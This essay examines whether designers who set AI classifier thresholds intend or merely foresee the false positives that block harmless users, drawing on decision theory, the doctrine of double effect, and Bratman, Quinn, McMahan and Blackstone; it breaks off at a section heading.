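# Foreseen versus intended harm when designers set classifier thresholds for AI systems

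## What does a designer decide when setting a classifier's threshold?

A classifier is a program that scores an input, such as a request to a chatbot or a post on a social network, for how likely it is to belong to a category. Developers of AI systems use classifiers to refuse dangerous requests, remove abusive posts and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. These classifiers do not separate harmful from harmless cases perfectly, so their designers must choose a threshold, the score above which the system takes one of these actions. They usually know roughly how many harmless cases the system will catch by mistake at that threshold.

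Philosophers, theologians and lawyers have long distinguished intended harm, which an agent aims at, from foreseen harm, which the agent expects but does not aim at. A person who loses an account over an innocent post is harmed, and the filter's designer expected this to happen to someone. Whether the designer also intended the harm depends partly on what choosing a threshold involves.

### Scores, errors and rates

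Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on machine learning, explains the choice with a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another a score of 0.51. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder. With the same scores and a threshold of 0.95, only the first email does.

Every such decision has one of four outcomes. The system may act on a harmful case (a true positive) or a harmless one (a false positive), or it may let through a harmless case (a true negative) or a harmful one (a false negative, or miss). Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A designer can eliminate false positives by acting on nothing, or misses by acting on everything, but either policy makes the classifier unnecessary.

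The same trade-off appears in filters for AI models. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) describes a detector of unsafe requests to models that accept images as well as text. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 to limit refusals of safe requests, and they note that operators can change it without retraining the model or the detector. The detector easily distinguished most kinds of unsafe request from safe ones across a range of thresholds, but one kind was harder to distinguish, and the choice of threshold mattered much more for it. In general, a better classifier can catch more unsafe requests without refusing more safe ones, while changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

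Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, or share of requests that are harmful, is 0.01%. The designer can choose between a lower threshold (A) and a higher one (B).

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful requests let through (misses) | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
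| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly acts on, and precision is the share of the cases it acts on that are harmful. Threshold A lets through 99 out of every 100 harmless requests, yet more than 99 out of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. This happens because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so blocking 1% of them means blocking about 100 harmless requests for every harmful request the system receives.

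Thomsen notes in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that precision helps a decision-maker judge how much weight to give a particular prediction, while a person can learn their odds of receiving a correct prediction from measures such as the false-positive rate. At threshold A, a harmless user has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked on each request, but an employee who reviews the blocked requests should expect nearly all of them to be innocent.

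The measure a designer adopts can determine which threshold they choose. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of software that detects AI-written text, considers teachers who want to avoid accusing honest students of using AI. They could set a maximum false-positive rate, or they could set a minimum precision and choose the threshold that catches the most AI-written essays while meeting it. In the example above, a maximum false-positive rate of 1% permits threshold A, but a minimum precision of 5%, which requires at least 5% of blocks to be correct, rules out A and permits threshold B.

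These rates are also estimates, and they depend on the traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of its monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary opening messages from one collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a similarly filtered sample from another collection. An error of that size would raise threshold A's wrongful blocks from 10,000 to between 20,000 and 36,000. A designer can therefore be certain that there will be thousands of false positives and still badly misjudge the number.

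### The cost rule

Choosing threshold A over threshold B catches 20 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 450 additional false positives for each additional catch. Whether that is too many depends on how bad each error is, which these figures don't measure.

Decision theory supplies a rule once somebody provides that measure. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose also that the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that of all the requests that score 0.3, about 30% really are harmful. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the two options have these expected costs:

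- Blocking the request costs (1 − p) × C_FP, since the block is a mistake only if the request is harmless.
- Letting the request through costs p × C_FN, since that is a mistake only if the request is harmful.

Blocking is the cheaper option when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

**block when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

Charles Elkan set out this result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it step by step. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is half as bad as a false positive, the threshold rises to two-thirds. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses this value in a study of how to allocate donated kidneys.

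If a miss is 450 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold falls to 1/451, or about 0.22%. A request with a 0.3% chance of being harmful is above the threshold, so the system blocks it, even though it is 99.7% likely to be harmless. This is not a malfunction, because, as Elkan observes, it can be optimal to act as if one class is true when the other is more probable. A bank may reasonably decline a very large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the bank bears the loss if it is not.

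The figure of 450 also fits the worked example. About 9,020 requests score between the two thresholds, and 20 of them are harmful, which is again 0.22%. If a miss is 450 times as bad as a false positive, thresholds A and B are about equally bad overall. Between the two, a designer should prefer A if they think a miss is a thousand times as bad, and B if they think it is a hundred times as bad.

The rule has two limits that matter for the moral argument. First, it needs accurate probabilities, which many classifiers do not produce. Some rank cases in the right order but give scores far too close to 0 or 1, so designers have to find a workable threshold by testing on known cases. Second, in its simplest form, the rule treats every false positive as equally bad. Refusing to answer an idle question counts the same as refusing to give a nurse a drug dose, even though the consequences for the people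 concerned are very different.

A designer cannot calculate a threshold without knowing the costs of both kinds of error. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests whether AI models recognize this. One problem describes a student at risk of dropping out and gives the cost of failing to help, but not the cost of an unnecessary intervention. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision. The ratio of the two costs similarly affects the decision whether to release an AI model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and regards an unsafe release as a hundred times as costly as a needless delay. That regulator would need at least 915 tests to rule out a failure that occurs once in a hundred tries, and at least 92,097 for one that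 occurs once in ten thousand.

### Where the ratio comes from

Data about requests can't show that a miss is 450 times as bad as a false positive. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves an ethical value judgement.

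Institutions routinely make such judgements. *Gatekeeping* (2026), an essay on the history of cold fusion, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas comparing hospitals with courts. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing heart attacks, and courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

Rudner anticipated the objection that a scientist need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave others to decide whether to act on it. He replied that to report a probability is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply succeeds, but the designer of a threshold cannot rely on the objection either way, because each request must either pass or not. An engineer who only builds a scoring program and hands over the scores may still be able to rely on the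 objection.

In *How do you quantify morality?* (2016), on the blog mathbabe, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil discussed a Los Angeles program meant to identify abused children. The program could contribute to removing a child from parents who would have done no harm, or to leaving a child with parents who would. O'Neil argued that its designers cannot claim it carries out a moral decision unless they decide how bad one error is relative to the other. People who mention only one of the harms are in effect setting that ratio at zero or infinity. O'Neil also discussed a Michigan system that wrongly accused upwards of 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. O'Neil suspected that somebody had greatly undercounted the harm of a false accusation, but added that the system was probably also just a bad program. That caveat is fair, because a large number of false positives may reflect low regard for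 the people flagged, a poor classifier, or both.

Choosing A over B commits a designer to treating one extra catch as worth at least 450 wrongful blocks, but the designer may never have considered that exchange rate. Rudner reconstructed what accepting a hypothesis logically requires, and expressly declined to claim that every working scientist consciously makes a value judgement. Statisticians often test at the 5% level out of habit, and a designer may pick a 1% false-positive rate for no better reason. The commitment is open to criticism, but it is not yet evidence of what the designer intended.

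### End, means and side effect

Whether an agent intends a result depends on the result's role in the agent's plan. An end is what the agent acts to achieve, and a means is something the agent brings about to achieve it. A side effect is a result that plays no part in achieving the end, though the agent may fully expect it. Agents intend their ends and means but merely foresee side effects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version of the standard illustration, which compares two wartime bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both may be equally certain of killing the same number of people. However, the terror bomber uses the deaths as a means to success, while the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if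 every civilian survived. Many people judge that terror bombing is wrong and that tactical bombing can be permissible.

The doctrine of double effect generalises that judgement. It is the view that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect though it would be wrong as an end or a means. Most accounts trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who defended killing in self-defence on the ground that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), gave what has become a classic statement. A person may perform an action that will foreseeably have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

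1. The action is in itself good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The cost rule bears only on the doctrine's requirement of a proportionately grave reason. It can help to show whether 20 more catches are worth 9,000 more wrongful blocks. It contains no term for whether those blocks are a means or a side effect, so a designer could follow the rule and still use some people's losses to achieve their purpose. Mangan warned that the doctrine itself is "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula" and that moralists frequently reach opposite conclusions about identical cases.

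The moral question about threshold A is whether its false positives are more like the deaths that the tactical bomber expects or the deaths that the terror bomber uses. They look like side effects, because blocking a harmless request does not stop any attack. But they can also seem intended, because the designer chooses to block everything above the line, and some developers openly choose a line that includes requests they believe are innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that the company deliberately set to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign. Deciding between the two descriptions requires a test for telling intention from foresight, and philosophers disagree about the test.

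Whether false positives count as a means or a side effect affects how much justification the designer needs. In traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine of double effect, no benefit can justify intentionally killing an innocent person. Few false positives are that grave, so the graded versions are the relevant ones for ordinary thresholds. In these, a benefit large enough to justify a harm as a side effect may be too small to justify the same harm as a means. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended a view of this kind, arguing that harming people by deliberately involving them in a plan requires more offsetting benefit than harming them incidentally. If Quinn is right and false positives belong in the more demanding category, a ratio of 450 to one might be indefensible even if it would be defensible for a side effect.

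Whether a harm is intended or merely foreseen does not by itself determine whether causing it is wrong. Surgeons intentionally remove limbs to save lives, and nobody thinks they act wrongly. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones could not defend it by explaining that the death was only foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people remain morally responsible for harms they merely foresee, and that plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect require them to minimize such harms.

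Blame is a separate issue from permissibility. Two designers might set the same unjustified threshold, one to drive certain users away and the other out of indifference to the errors. Both act wrongly, but most of us would blame the first more. The law similarly distinguishes intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, each of which can support a different kind of liability, with different defences and penalties. A designer who is cleared of intentional harm may therefore still be liable for taking a risk that no reasonable person would have taken.

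## How can we tell whether a false positive is intended or only foreseen?

Suppose a beekeeper asks a chatbot how to fill a hive with acid vapour to kill mites, an ordinary treatment. The chatbot's filter for chemical weapons requests scores the question above the threshold and blocks it, so the beekeeper has to find a manual instead and treats the hive a week late. The designer didn't know about this beekeeper but expected about 10,000 mistakes of this kind per million requests, as at threshold A.

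Intuition is a poor guide to whether the designer intended the refusal. Experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that people more readily call a bad result intentional when they disapprove of it. Philosophers have instead proposed tests based on the structure of the agent's plan.

### Would the plan fail without the harm?

The simplest test is whether the action would at least partly fail if the effect did not occur. According to R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, an intended effect meets this test because it gives the agent at least part of the reason for acting, whereas a side effect that is only foreseen makes no difference to the action's success. Duff's example is Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his Fenian (Irish republican) friends escape. The explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby, and a court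 convicted Barrett of murder. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend the deaths even if he foresaw them, because his plan required only a hole in the wall.

To apply this test to the filter, we state the designer's purpose and ask whether it would be achieved just as well without the harm. The purpose is to stop people from getting help with chemical weapons. If every harmless request had scored below the threshold, the filter would still have blocked the same 90 of the 100 harmful ones, and the designer would have preferred that result. On this test, then, the designer does not intend the false positives. An engineer who lowered the threshold to discredit the filter, by provoking complaints from innocent users, would intend them, because that plan would fail without wrongful blocks.

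A designer can be certain that a threshold will produce false positives without intending them, just as the tactical bomber can be certain that civilians will die without intending their deaths. Accepting a false-positive rate of 20% rather than 1% may be a much worse choice, but it doesn't show that the designer intends the errors.

Duff does not think that agents like Barrett escape responsibility. He distinguishes what people intend from what they bring about intentionally, which includes expected side effects that gave them a reason not to act. If you cross a snowy lawn and nobody cares about the footprints, it would be odd to say that you marked the snow intentionally, but if there was a reason to leave the snow unmarked, others can ask you why you walked there. Duff applies the same distinction to an example from the judge Lord Bridge, who held that a man who boards a Manchester-bound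 plane to get out of London intends to travel to Manchester. Duff replies that if the man took the first available plane, he does not intend to travel to Manchester, because landing at Luton would not have defeated his purpose. But if he dislikes Manchester, he goes there intentionally, because he boards the plane despite its destination.

Similarly, the designer intends to run the filter even though it blocks harmless requests. The designer did not run it in order to refuse the beekeeper, but she is still entitled to a justification.

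Some writers use "intend" more broadly. Duff explains that Jeremy Bentham called expected side effects "obliquely" intentional because he saw no crucial moral difference between them and the effects an agent acts to produce. Bentham and Duff could therefore agree on every fact about the designer's plan but disagree about whether to call the false positives intended.

### What does the designer plan around?

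Another approach is to look at what intentions do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people are planning creatures who often settle in advance on what they will do, and he rejects the view that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. If Bratman is right, we can look for an intention in the planning that follows from it.

A person can think hard about a harm without intending it. In Bratman's version of the tactical bomber case, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, the pilot has worried a lot about the children in a school beside his target and has weighed their deaths against the military gain. On the commonsense view, he still does not intend to kill them. By the same reasoning, carefully estimating the number of false positives does not by itself make them part of a designer's plan.

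In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2023) applies three roles of intention from Bratman to a man named Ben. A billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping, discovers a family inside and carries on for the money.

People who intend a result have to work out how to bring it about. Ben has to work out how to fill the house with gas, but not how to make sure the family dies. The designer likewise looks for ways to catch more weapons requests, not for ways to refuse more beekeepers. The designer may well search for harmless requests that the filter blocks, but only to correct those mistakes.

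People who intend an outcome also tend to reject plans that would prevent it. Suppose a colleague proposes that the filter ignore a list of common farming treatments, which would spare 2,000 harmless requests without letting any attack through. A designer who intended the false positives would have a reason to reject the list, while one who only foresaw them would welcome it. Rejecting the list would not prove bad intent, since it might be expensive to maintain, but the designer's reasons would help show whether the false positives were intended.

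Finally, people usually try to achieve what they intend and adjust if they fall short. Ben would not try to stop the family from escaping. If a month passed without any false positives, the designer might check that the reporting tool was working, but would not lower the threshold to produce more.

This approach has a practical advantage over the failure test because planning leaves evidence. Meeting notes, rejected proposals and changes to a threshold can show what a team was trying to achieve. But a designer who never thinks about false positives also passes all three checks, because someone can be indifferent to a harm without intending it.

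### A false-positive rate as a target

Some teams do appear to lower a threshold until enough false positives turn up. They choose a false-positive rate and adjust the threshold to match it, rather than working out a cost ratio. The study of safety monitors described earlier did this with a rate of 1%. Suppose a team allows the same rate. In tests, its filter wrongly blocks only 0.2% of harmless requests and catches 75 of every 100 harmful ones. The team lowers the threshold until the rate reaches 1%, and the filter now catches 90. The team has accepted about 8,000 more wrongful blocks per million requests in exchange for 15 more catches.

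By Bratman's three roles of intention, the team appears to have intended to make errors. They worked out how to raise the false positive rate, rejected thresholds that left it at 0.5%, and kept adjusting until it reached 1%.

The natural reply is that the 1% false positive rate is a ceiling, and the team wants as many catches as possible without exceeding it. Lowering the threshold can only add catches or leave them unchanged, so a team that keeps lowering it to find more will normally stop at the ceiling. Doctors testing a new cancer drug often do something similar. They expect stronger doses to work better, so they raise the dose until a set share of patients suffer serious side effects, and we don't conclude from this that they are trying to make patients ill.

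We can test this reply by changing the case so that allowing more false positives no longer catches more harmful requests. Suppose the filter already catches all 100 harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.2%. A team that wants to catch harmful requests would leave the threshold alone. If it lowered the threshold anyway, it would be pursuing a higher false positive rate for its own sake, or following a procedure having forgotten its purpose. Or suppose an engineer offers to reach a 1% rate by blocking harmless requests at random. A team aiming at that rate should find this as good as lowering the threshold, and quicker, but any real team would think it absurd.

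The reply therefore works for a team that would stop in the first case and refuse in the second. An engineer whose manager says "hit 1%" does aim at that number, but usually on a stored set of test requests, where no user is waiting for an answer. The engineer uses the number to choose the threshold. The filter wrongly blocks real users only later, once it is in use, and those blocks still don't help the team.

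Using a ceiling on false positives to choose a threshold can still be careless. Suppose raising the false positive rate from 0.9% to 1% adds about 1,000 wrongful blocks and one catch. A team that would accept at most 450 wrongful blocks per catch should not make that change, but a team working to a 1% ceiling makes it automatically because it gives no weight to false positives below the ceiling. This is a serious criticism of the team's judgement, whether or not the team intends the errors.

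### Choosing the whole package

One could also argue more generally that the team intends its errors. The team compared two packages of outcomes, one with 75 catches and about 2,000 wrongful blocks and the other with 90 catches and about 10,000 wrongful blocks, and chose the second. If choosing a package means deciding on everything in it, and people intend whatever they decide to do, then the team intends the roughly 10,000 wrongful blocks.

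Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, accepts that a rational decision includes the costs the agent has considered. In his example, a father can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom argues that the father has not fully settled what to do, because he has not yet accepted the cost of his choice. A team makes the same mistake if it decides to catch 90 attacks but treats blocking the beekeepers as something it merely predicts.

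The remaining response is to deny that people intend everything they decide on. Bratman held that we choose whole scenarios but sometimes leave parts out of our intentions because intending them would conflict with our personal policies. Ben, for example, might have a policy against killing innocent people. Peet objects that policies allow exceptions, and that someone who knowingly breaks a policy can still be inconsistent. Rozeboom objects that a person with no relevant policy would have no reason to leave the side effects out. On Bratman's account, oddly, a scrupulous team with a policy against blocking innocent users would not intend a filter's false positives, while a callous team that chose the same threshold for the same purpose might.

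Rozeboom's own solution starts with how people deliberate. To consider an action, they must give it a purpose, so they form a conditional intention. For example, the team intends that if it decides to lower the threshold, it will do so to catch more attacks. The wrongful blocks affect whether the team goes ahead, but they were never part of that purpose, so the team decides to accept them without intending them.

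Peet keeps the link between deciding and intending, and proposes that intentions involve a comparison. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. If he could keep pumping and spare them, he would. Similarly, the team intends to block 10,000 harmless requests rather than settle for 75 catches, but it does not intend to block them rather than let them through. The proposal explains why "they chose this" and "they didn't want this" can both seem right. It doesn't settle which comparison matters morally, and someone defending the team will naturally pick the one that makes the team look better.

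### The closeness problem

So far the tests have mostly concerned the error, but the designer also has to account for the block. The designer built the filter to refuse every request above the threshold, and the beekeeper's was above it. The failure test therefore gives two answers, depending on what we imagine had been different. If the request had scored lower and passed, nothing in the plan would have failed, but if it had passed with the same score, part of the plan would have failed, because the designer would have treated that as a malfunction.

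If the designer intends the block, it is hard to see how the harm that comes with it could be a mere side effect. This is a form of the closeness problem, the difficulty of separating an intended means from a harm that almost inevitably accompanies it. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes the classic example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as flood water rises, and the explorers have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow the man into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But she admitted that defenders of double effect would find it hard to say how close a harm must be to the means to count as intended.

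Jonathan Bennett extended the explorers' excuse to a terror bomber, who, he argued, doesn't strictly need anyone to die, because the civilians only have to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, on which agents intend only what they believe is strictly necessary for their purpose. Suppose a platform closes some accounts that it knows are innocent, to frighten real abusers. The accounts only need to look closed for a few weeks, so on the narrow conception the platform does not intend their owners' losses. Most people would reject that defence. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, a defence of double effect, warns that if intentions are this fine-grained, there is almost no situation in which an agent must intend harm.

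We could instead treat anything close enough to an intended means as intended too. McMahan points out that this would also count as intended some harms that many defenders of double effect want to allow. Followers of Aquinas hold that a person who can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower may intend to incapacitate the attacker and merely foresee his death. But if killing the civilians is close enough to making them seem dead to count as intended, killing the attacker is probably close enough to incapacitating him.

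How close the harm is to what the designer intends depends on what the filter does. When the chatbot refuses the beekeeper, it withholds an answer. Her late treatment of the hive is a further event, which would not have happened if she had owned a good manual, so a designer can plausibly call it a side effect. It is much harder to say that about the loss of an account that a platform wrongly closes, because the system was built to take away accounts that score above the threshold.

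Philosophers have not agreed on a criterion of closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the closeness objection may be an unsolved dilemma.

### Is the harmless user involved in the plan?

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by looking at how an agent involves other people. He distinguished direct from indirect harmful agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and that involvement at least partly causes them harm. In indirect agency, either the agent does not intend to involve the victims in this way, or the intended involvement does not contribute to the harm. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because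 it offensively presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

The platform that closes innocent accounts to frighten abusers clearly exercises direct agency, because it uses the account holders whether or not it strictly intends their losses. The designer of the weapons filter does not seem to use the beekeeper in this way, since the filter would have caught just as many attacks if the beekeeper had never visited the site.

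However, a critic could point out that the filter has to score everyone in order to find the attackers. The designer deliberately puts every user through this process to serve the designer's purpose, and it harms some of them, so this might be direct agency after all. That depends on how closely the harm must be connected to the part of a person's involvement that serves the purpose. Fischer et al. illustrate this difficulty with a story about Jack, who wants to be alone with Mary in a library. He lures Sam away by inventing a concert at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. On the plain reading of Quinn's definition, Jack's agency is direct, although he was not aiming at anything like Sam's death.

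One could tighten the definition of direct agency so that the harm must come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. Jack's agency would then no longer be direct, because Sam's absence from the library helped Jack, but the drive killed Sam. Fischer and colleagues reply that the terror bomber's agency could then fail to count as direct too, because the bomber benefits from the civilians seeming dead, while their actual deaths are what harm them. The filter has the same structure as Jack's plan, since scoring the beekeeper is useful to the designer but being blocked hurts her. Her treatment may be direct agency on the plain reading and is indirect on the tighter one, so the closeness problem recurs here.

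McMahan, who calls his paper a friendly revision of Quinn, found further cases that challenge Quinn's definition. Suppose you ask your wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close your car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million risk of lightning, and lightning kills him. You deliberately involved him in your plans and he died as a result, so your innocent request seems objectionable under Quinn's definition. So does summoning people for jury service, which restricts their liberty. To avoid these results, Quinn limited the principle to acts that would violate somebody's rights whatever the agent's intention. McMahan replied with a second case, in which an heir makes the same request of his uncle hoping that lightning will strike. Asking someone to close a car window violates no right, but the heir's purpose is plainly objectionable.

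McMahan therefore looks at what the agent strictly intends for the person. On his revised definition, the agency is direct if the agent intends to affect or involve someone in their plans and an intended effect on that person meets one of three conditions:

1. The effect is itself bad for the person.
2. The agent believes that the same effect is bad for the person under another description.
3. The agent believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause significant harm or a high probability of it.

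McMahan's definition refers to high probability, which excuses the ordinary nephew or niece, whose request carries only a tiny risk, and makes the definition relevant to thresholds. If the designer intends each user to have a request scored, the chance of a wrongful block is 1%, which is low, and a single refusal is rarely a significant harm. But a person who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors are independent. Errors usually aren't independent, so a poet may never be blocked, while a beekeeper who asks about acid vapour may be blocked every time. The definition leaves open whether to count the probability per request, per year or per kind of user.

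The answer changes again if we describe the designer as intending to refuse everyone whose request scores above the threshold. Those people are then certain to be refused, and if the refusal deprives them of something important, it counts as direct agency under McMahan's definition.

Even then, the designer might have a defence. McMahan argues that some conditions, which he calls "nullifiers", cancel the usual objection to harming people directly. One is consent, which users arguably give when they knowingly accept a filtered service, though few people read the terms. It can also be acceptable to intend for people what is in fact their duty, and McMahan explains jury service this way. Perhaps users have a duty to put up with a little screening that protects others, but it is harder to believe that they have a duty to lose an account their business depends on. *Three Cheers for Double Effect*,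 a later defence of Quinn's distinction, limits it to foreseen harm that is necessary for the good and is the least serious harm available. A designer who could have used a better classifier at no extra cost would not meet these conditions.

The designer doesn't intend the 1% risk of error, though a person can intend a risk without intending the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to impose a risk of death, because the risky operation is the means of lowering an even greater risk. The designer exposes everyone to the filter as a means of catching attackers, but the chance of error doesn't help catch them, and a filter without it would work better.

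### Can a machine apply these tests?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into conditions that a computer can check. Their conditions closely follow Mangan's four, except that the action's net benefit must exceed a set amount. They also added a requirement that the agent prefer not to be in the situation at all, but left it out of the formal version because it was too difficult to compute.

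Their test for whether a harm is a means resembles the failure test. The program removes the entities involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. They tried it on two runaway-trolley cases, counting each death as −1 and requiring a net benefit above 0.5. In one case, a switch diverts the trolley from two people onto a track with one. If the program removes that person, the two still survive, so the death is a side effect. In the other, the agent pushes someone in front of the trolley to stop it. Without that person, the two die, so the program rejects the push.

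If we remove the beekeeper and her request, the filter still catches the attackers, which suggests that blocking her request is a side effect. But the result depends on how a programmer writes the harm as a formula. If the formula includes the filter that blocked the request, we have to remove the filter too. It then no longer catches the attackers, so the harm could be classified as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when two events share objects, and call it "far from perfect".

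A harm known only as a rate creates a more basic difficulty, because their program can't represent uncertainty, such as a 1% chance that a given user will be wrongly blocked. A programmer could instead enter the expected total as a certain loss of 10,000 requests, and the program could then weigh the costs and benefits. But this treats an estimate as a fact, and it leaves no particular user for the program to remove. The program must also be given the intentions of the system under examination, since the program's designers insist that intentions can't always be worked out from a list of costs and benefits. If people disagreed about what a filter's designer intended, somebody would have to settle the dispute before running the program.

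### Where the tests part

The plain filter's false positives count as only foreseen under the failure test, Bratman's three roles and the removal test. The designer has no use for the errors, doesn't plan to produce them and would gladly be rid of them. The same is true of a team that works to a 1% ceiling, provided it would stop lowering the threshold once there was nothing more to catch. The platform that closes innocent accounts to frighten abusers intends at least the closures, because its plan depends on them.

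The disagreement is about whether the designer intends the harm done by the block. On the narrow conception, everything the beekeeper suffers is a side effect, but on a looser standard of closeness, the designer intends at least the loss of the answer. On McMahan's definition, the verdict depends on when we describe the plan. Before any request arrives, the designer is exposing a million users to a small risk. Once the scores are in, the filter refuses about 10,090 particular requests because the designer decided that requests with such scores should be refused.

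## Is a person wrongly flagged a side effect or a mistaken target?

The tactical bomber aims at a factory, and bystanders die because they live next door. The beekeeper's position is different. The filter scored her question and refused it, as the designer had set it to do for questions with that score, rather than refusing her as a side effect of refusing an attacker.

A wrongly flagged person is more like a farmer whom a sentry shoots at dusk, mistaking his hoe for a rifle, than like a bystander killed in an attack on someone else. The sentry meant to hit the farmer but was wrong about who he was. The doctrine of double effect separates targets from bystanders, and a mistaken target does not fit neatly into either group.

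### Blocking this person and blocking a harmless person

Suppose an employee reviews the beekeeper's question by hand and refuses it because he believes she is planning an attack. He intends to block her, and she is harmless, but that doesn't mean he intends to block a harmless person, because he would have answered if he had known about the hive. A colleague who knows about the hive and refuses anyway, to meet a daily quota of refusals, intends both to block her and to block a harmless person.

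Whether double effect restricts the employee's refusal depends on which intention matters. If the doctrine restricts any harm we deliberately do to someone, the refusal is an intended harm, and the employee's mistake at most excuses it. If it restricts only harm we mean to do to innocent people, it doesn't apply to him. The narrower reading fits single mistakes well, since nobody would put the sentry in the same category as a soldier who shoots farmers on purpose.

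The designer, however, is more like a commander who orders sentries to fire at anyone carrying a long object after sunset. Unlike the sentry, who is mistaken about one man, the commander correctly believes that the order will kill some farmers. Every state that runs criminal courts is in a similar position, which philosophers of punishment have debated at length.

### Blackstone's ratio

Criminal courts in the United States and many other countries convict when the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard lawyers customarily take to mean at least 90% confidence. Many people associate this standard with the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

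Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, points out that other writers have chosen very different ratios. The medieval philosopher Moses Maimonides preferred acquitting a thousand guilty people to executing one innocent person. Voltaire treated the two errors as nearly equal, and Otto von Bismarck reportedly thought it better for ten innocent men to suffer than for one guilty man to escape.

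Walen derives the standard of proof from how bad it is to acquit a guilty person (V_AG) and how bad it is to convict an innocent one (V_CI).

**convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + V_AG / V_CI)**

This is the cost rule for blocking in another form, with a wrongful conviction as the false positive and a wrongful acquittal as the miss. Reading each ratio as a comparison of costs gives these thresholds:

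| Whose ratio | Errors treated as about equally bad | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Maimonides | 1 innocent person executed, 1,000 guilty acquitted | 99.9% |
| Blackstone | 1 innocent person punished, 10 guilty escape | 91% |
| Voltaire | 1 innocent person condemned, about 1 guilty saved | just over 50% |
| Bismarck (reportedly) | 10 innocent people punished, 1 guilty escapes | 9% |
| A designer indifferent between thresholds A and B | 450 harmless requests blocked, 1 harmful request missed | 0.22% |

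The ratios compare how bad the errors are, not how often they occur. The number of wrongful convictions also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can recognise them. Low thresholds also arise outside filtering. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) considers a doctor for whom an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. By the same rule, that doctor would treat anyone with more than a 20% chance of cancer.

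### Must retributivists give up punishment?

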